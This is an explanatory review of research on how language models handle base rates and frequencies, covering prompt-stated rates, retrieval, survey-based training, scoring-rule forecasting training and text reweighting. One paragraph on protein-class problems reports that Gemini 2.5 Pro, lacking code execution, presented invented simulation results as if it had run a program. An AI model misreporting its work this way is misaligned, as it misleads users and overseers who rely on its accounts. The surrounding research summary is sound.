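Early evidence suggested that models make little use of a rate stated in the prompt. *CogBias* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues told small open models how often a coin lands on heads, then measured the probability of "heads" as the next word in a sentence about a flip. Models without instruction tuning gave "heads" a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated rate. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when told that the coin always or never landed on heads.

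Examples influenced these models more than the statement did. Listing as few as three past flips in the prompt improved the match considerably, although even 100 didn't make it perfect. When a coin's bias changed halfway through a series, the models updated their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave less weight to older flips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' starting beliefs were a bigger problem than how they updated them.

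As in the experiment on Italian teachers, the test was to continue a text, which favours examples over statements.

Current models use a base rate when the question calls for one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the accuracy of a test and a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. One version used the test from the example above, for which the right answers at those base rates are 8.3%, 50% and 79%.

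Jhang measured how much the log-odds of the models' answers rose as the log-odds of the base rate rose. The slope should be 1, and would be 0 for a model that ignored the base rate. When they answered directly, all six models had slopes near 1 and very small errors. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made Claude's answers about one percentage point worse.

Small models still have trouble when the numbers are embedded in a story. In a pilot with only four stories per condition, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3 8B by 30. GPT-4o mini's error fell to about 6 points when the prompt required it to write down the prior, then the effect of the evidence, then the answer. Its error rose to 19 points when the prompt required five estimates in any order.

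Reasoning makes a large difference on more complicated problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented proteins that no model could have read about. They gave models the prior probability of each of eight protein classes and the properties of six experiments, then reported experimental results one at a time. The newer models often identified the most likely class without reasoning, but gave it too much or too little probability. When they reasoned, they came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

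In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so a program has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run programs, it reported invented results as if it had run one. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and nearly matched the exact calculation.

None of this makes the supplied rate accurate. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite nearly always added up to 100%. A model that says heart disease causes 3% of deaths and other things cause 97% would also pass that test, even though 3% is far too low.

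A model that can do the calculation may still not use a rate when the subject suggests a different answer. GPT-4o mini still rated Hispanic neighbourhoods lower when its prompt included how their crime ranked in the city. No one seems to have repeated that test with a current reasoning model.

### Looking up a number and reading more articles

Searching for news and searching for a statistical table are both retrieval, but they correct different errors. A model that estimated causes of death from their share of New York Times coverage would attribute 2.8% of deaths to heart disease, even if it read every article perfectly. Reading ten times as many articles would only increase its confidence in that figure. A mortality table gives the true share, which is 29%.

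Models are fairly good at judging proportions in a collection of texts. In *Beyond Facts*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 YouTube comments about each of 20 films and songs, all released after the models' training data ended. The models had to estimate what share of comments were positive, what share were about each topic, and how the two combined. Each model's score is 1 minus the share of comments it puts in the wrong category overall.

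| | Single shares | Shares within a group | Combined shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Equal shares for every category | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.1 misplaced about 7% of the comments when estimating single shares and 15% when combining topic and attitude. More reasoning helped, up to a point. The models couldn't use tools in this test. Labelling each comment and having a program count the labels would probably be more accurate than relying on an overall impression.

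Even a perfect tally describes only the 50 comments. If 30% of them are negative, the share among all comments could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. People who comment also aren't typical of people who watched the film. To infer the audience's views from the comments, a model would need a reporting rate that the comments don't contain, namely how much more likely an annoyed viewer is to comment than a contented one.

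Looking up statistics avoids this problem when someone has already collected the relevant data. GPT-4.1's failure on narrow groups in the American benchmark suggests that searching web pages for the figure may not be enough. Querying the underlying survey records would be better. For example, a program could select the 16- to 17-year-olds in the survey, apply the survey's weights and calculate the share who have used marijuana. This would be almost guaranteed to succeed on that benchmark, because the correct answers come from the same records.

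It is less reliable for small groups. If a survey has only 50 people of the relevant age, education and income, and 3 of them say yes, the observed share is 6%, but the true one could plausibly be 2% or 15%. The model's own estimate is then worth something. Suppose it says 15%, with about as much confidence as if it had seen 20 people of whom 3 said yes. Adding the two sets of cases gives

(3 + 3) / (20 + 50) = 8.6%

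This is the standard Bayesian calculation for a proportion, and it gives the survey more weight as the number of respondents grows. It fits Renda and colleagues' finding that combining a model's prior with a few real cases usually helps. But the calculation only works well if the model's confidence is reasonable, which it often wasn't in their tests.

### Training on population data

Training can put the right frequencies into the model, so that it needs no correction or search. Developers can do this with survey results by asking a question about a group and penalising the model by

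−Σ P(answer | group) × log Q(answer | group)

where P is the survey's share for each answer and Q is the model's probability. This is the cross-entropy from pretraining with people in place of words. If 25% of a group says yes, the model therefore learns to give "yes" 25%.

The published results covered earlier are modest. Stories about survey respondents hardly helped two small models, and training on Mexican survey answers improved estimates of the national average but not estimates for groups within Mexico.

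The penalty may explain why models learn the average first. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of an equally large one say yes, and a model starts by answering 20% for both. Moving both answers to 50% removes 92% of the avoidable penalty, and correcting the answer for each group removes the other 8%. Training therefore pushes the model much harder toward the national figure than toward the differences between groups. Those differences are also hard to distinguish from chance when each group has few respondents. Training on how each group differs from the average might help, but improvements in one country might not carry over to another where age or education divides people differently.

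### Training on what happened

For forecasts there is no survey to copy, but every resolved question has an outcome. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it considers right. The Brier score is an example. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. A model that keeps trying to lower its Brier score therefore has no reason to exaggerate or to hedge.

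In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on 7,076 questions drawn from the news. They gave the model only information available before a cutoff date. It made eight attempts at each question, and training made it more likely to reason in ways that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers trained separate versions with five scoring rules, then tested them on 965 other questions.

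| Scoring rule in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All the rules helped, but the one that concentrates on probabilities near 50% helped least. It gives a model little reward for lowering an estimate from 15% to 5%, which matters on questions where most answers are no. The differences among the other rules are small, and each version was trained only once in the main comparison.

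The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original, so they may have mostly learned that newsworthy possibilities seldom happen. The identity from the section on forecasts limits how much of the improvement this could explain. The gap between the average forecast and the share of yes answers can't exceed the calibration error, so its square was at most 0.012 in the original model. The Brier-trained version improved by 0.021, so correcting the average forecast accounts for at most a little over half of the improvement. The ordering of the forecasts also improved slightly, which a uniform shift couldn't achieve.

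This still doesn't show that the gains would carry over to questions with a different share of yes answers. The share was 27.0% in training and 28.5% in the test, and both sets came from the same process for turning news into questions. A model that learned to expect a yes about 27% of the time would do well on this test but badly on other questions, such as whether scheduled events will go ahead. A fairer test would train on one kind of question and measure calibration on another, without refitting anything.

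### Changing the text

The most direct response to reporting bias is to change the training text. If a thing's share of the text is proportional to its real-world frequency times its reporting rate, weighting each document by 1 divided by the reporting rate would make that share match the thing's share of real-world events. For the New York Times, this would mean keeping about one in every 445 homicide articles, or repeating each heart disease article 445 times. Cutting the homicide articles would lose most of the information about homicide, while repeating the heart disease articles would take much more computation. The developer would also need the death counts to work out the reporting rates.

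Reweighting would also change the wrong thing for some purposes. By the cross-entropy argument, it would alter how the model continues "He died of", so more characters in its fiction would die of heart disease, which isn't clearly an improvement. It might do little for a question about the number of deaths, which the model can answer from a mortality table.

Adding documents that state the correct figures looks more promising for such questions. The experiments with inserted claims suggest that a few thousand consistent documents can make a model believe a plausible claim, and a correct statistic should be easier to teach than a false one. Changing the tuning examples can also work, as it did for OLMo 2's answers about the current year.

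Cross-Care found that none of the general alignment methods it tested brought a model's ranking of patient groups closer to real disease prevalence. No published study appears to have reweighted a full pretraining collection by reporting rate and then measured the resulting model's frequency estimates.

### Which frequency should a model match?

How common a disease is depends on which patients are counted, so a model has no single frequency to match. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the three most likely diagnoses in each of 322 radiology quiz cases. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when they told the model that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely than usual, and fell to 59.9% when they told it that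 the patient had come to a primary care clinic.

The model arguably responded correctly to the misleading prompt, which said the cases came from a primary care clinic. Patients there mostly have common diseases, so the model should favour those diseases. Its answers were worse only because the cases really came from a quiz. This reading is simpler than the researchers' comparison of the prompt to an attack that corrupts a model's training data. A developer who tuned the model to score well on such quizzes would make it suggest rare diseases too often in a clinic.

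Choosing a narrower population can change the answer as much as correcting an error. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) points out that doctors want the probability for a patient with particular characteristics, while the usual calculation uses only the test result. Suppose 0.2% of people under 40 have a disease, and 3% of people over 60. With the test from the earlier example, a positive result means a 1.8% chance of disease for someone in the younger group and 22% for someone in the older group. The test may also be more accurate for some patients than for others, which would change the likelihood ratio. But each extra characteristic leaves fewer people to count, so a more specific rate eventually becomes less reliable than a broader one.

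The period matters most for rare events with very uneven death tolls. The 16 American deaths from terrorism in 2023 are the right figure for a question about that year. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, which alone averages about 130 deaths a year from 2001 to 2023. Estimating the danger next year requires a judgment about how likely another such attack is, which can't be determined from either figure.

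For some purposes, a group's frequency is the wrong goal, especially when there is better evidence about the individual. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. In other experiments, the models condemned a person for using base rates about men and women. The researchers call this hypocrisy because the models had used such rates themselves.

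However, in at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever operated is the doctor, regardless of what share of doctors are men. Claude's answers were consistent with this when it gave those estimates first. In all 210 sessions, it put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 100%, whether the surgeon was the man or the woman. By the models' own figures, it would be a mistake to think that a woman who had operated was less likely to be the doctor than a man who had, and a model could criticise someone for thinking so without hypocrisy.
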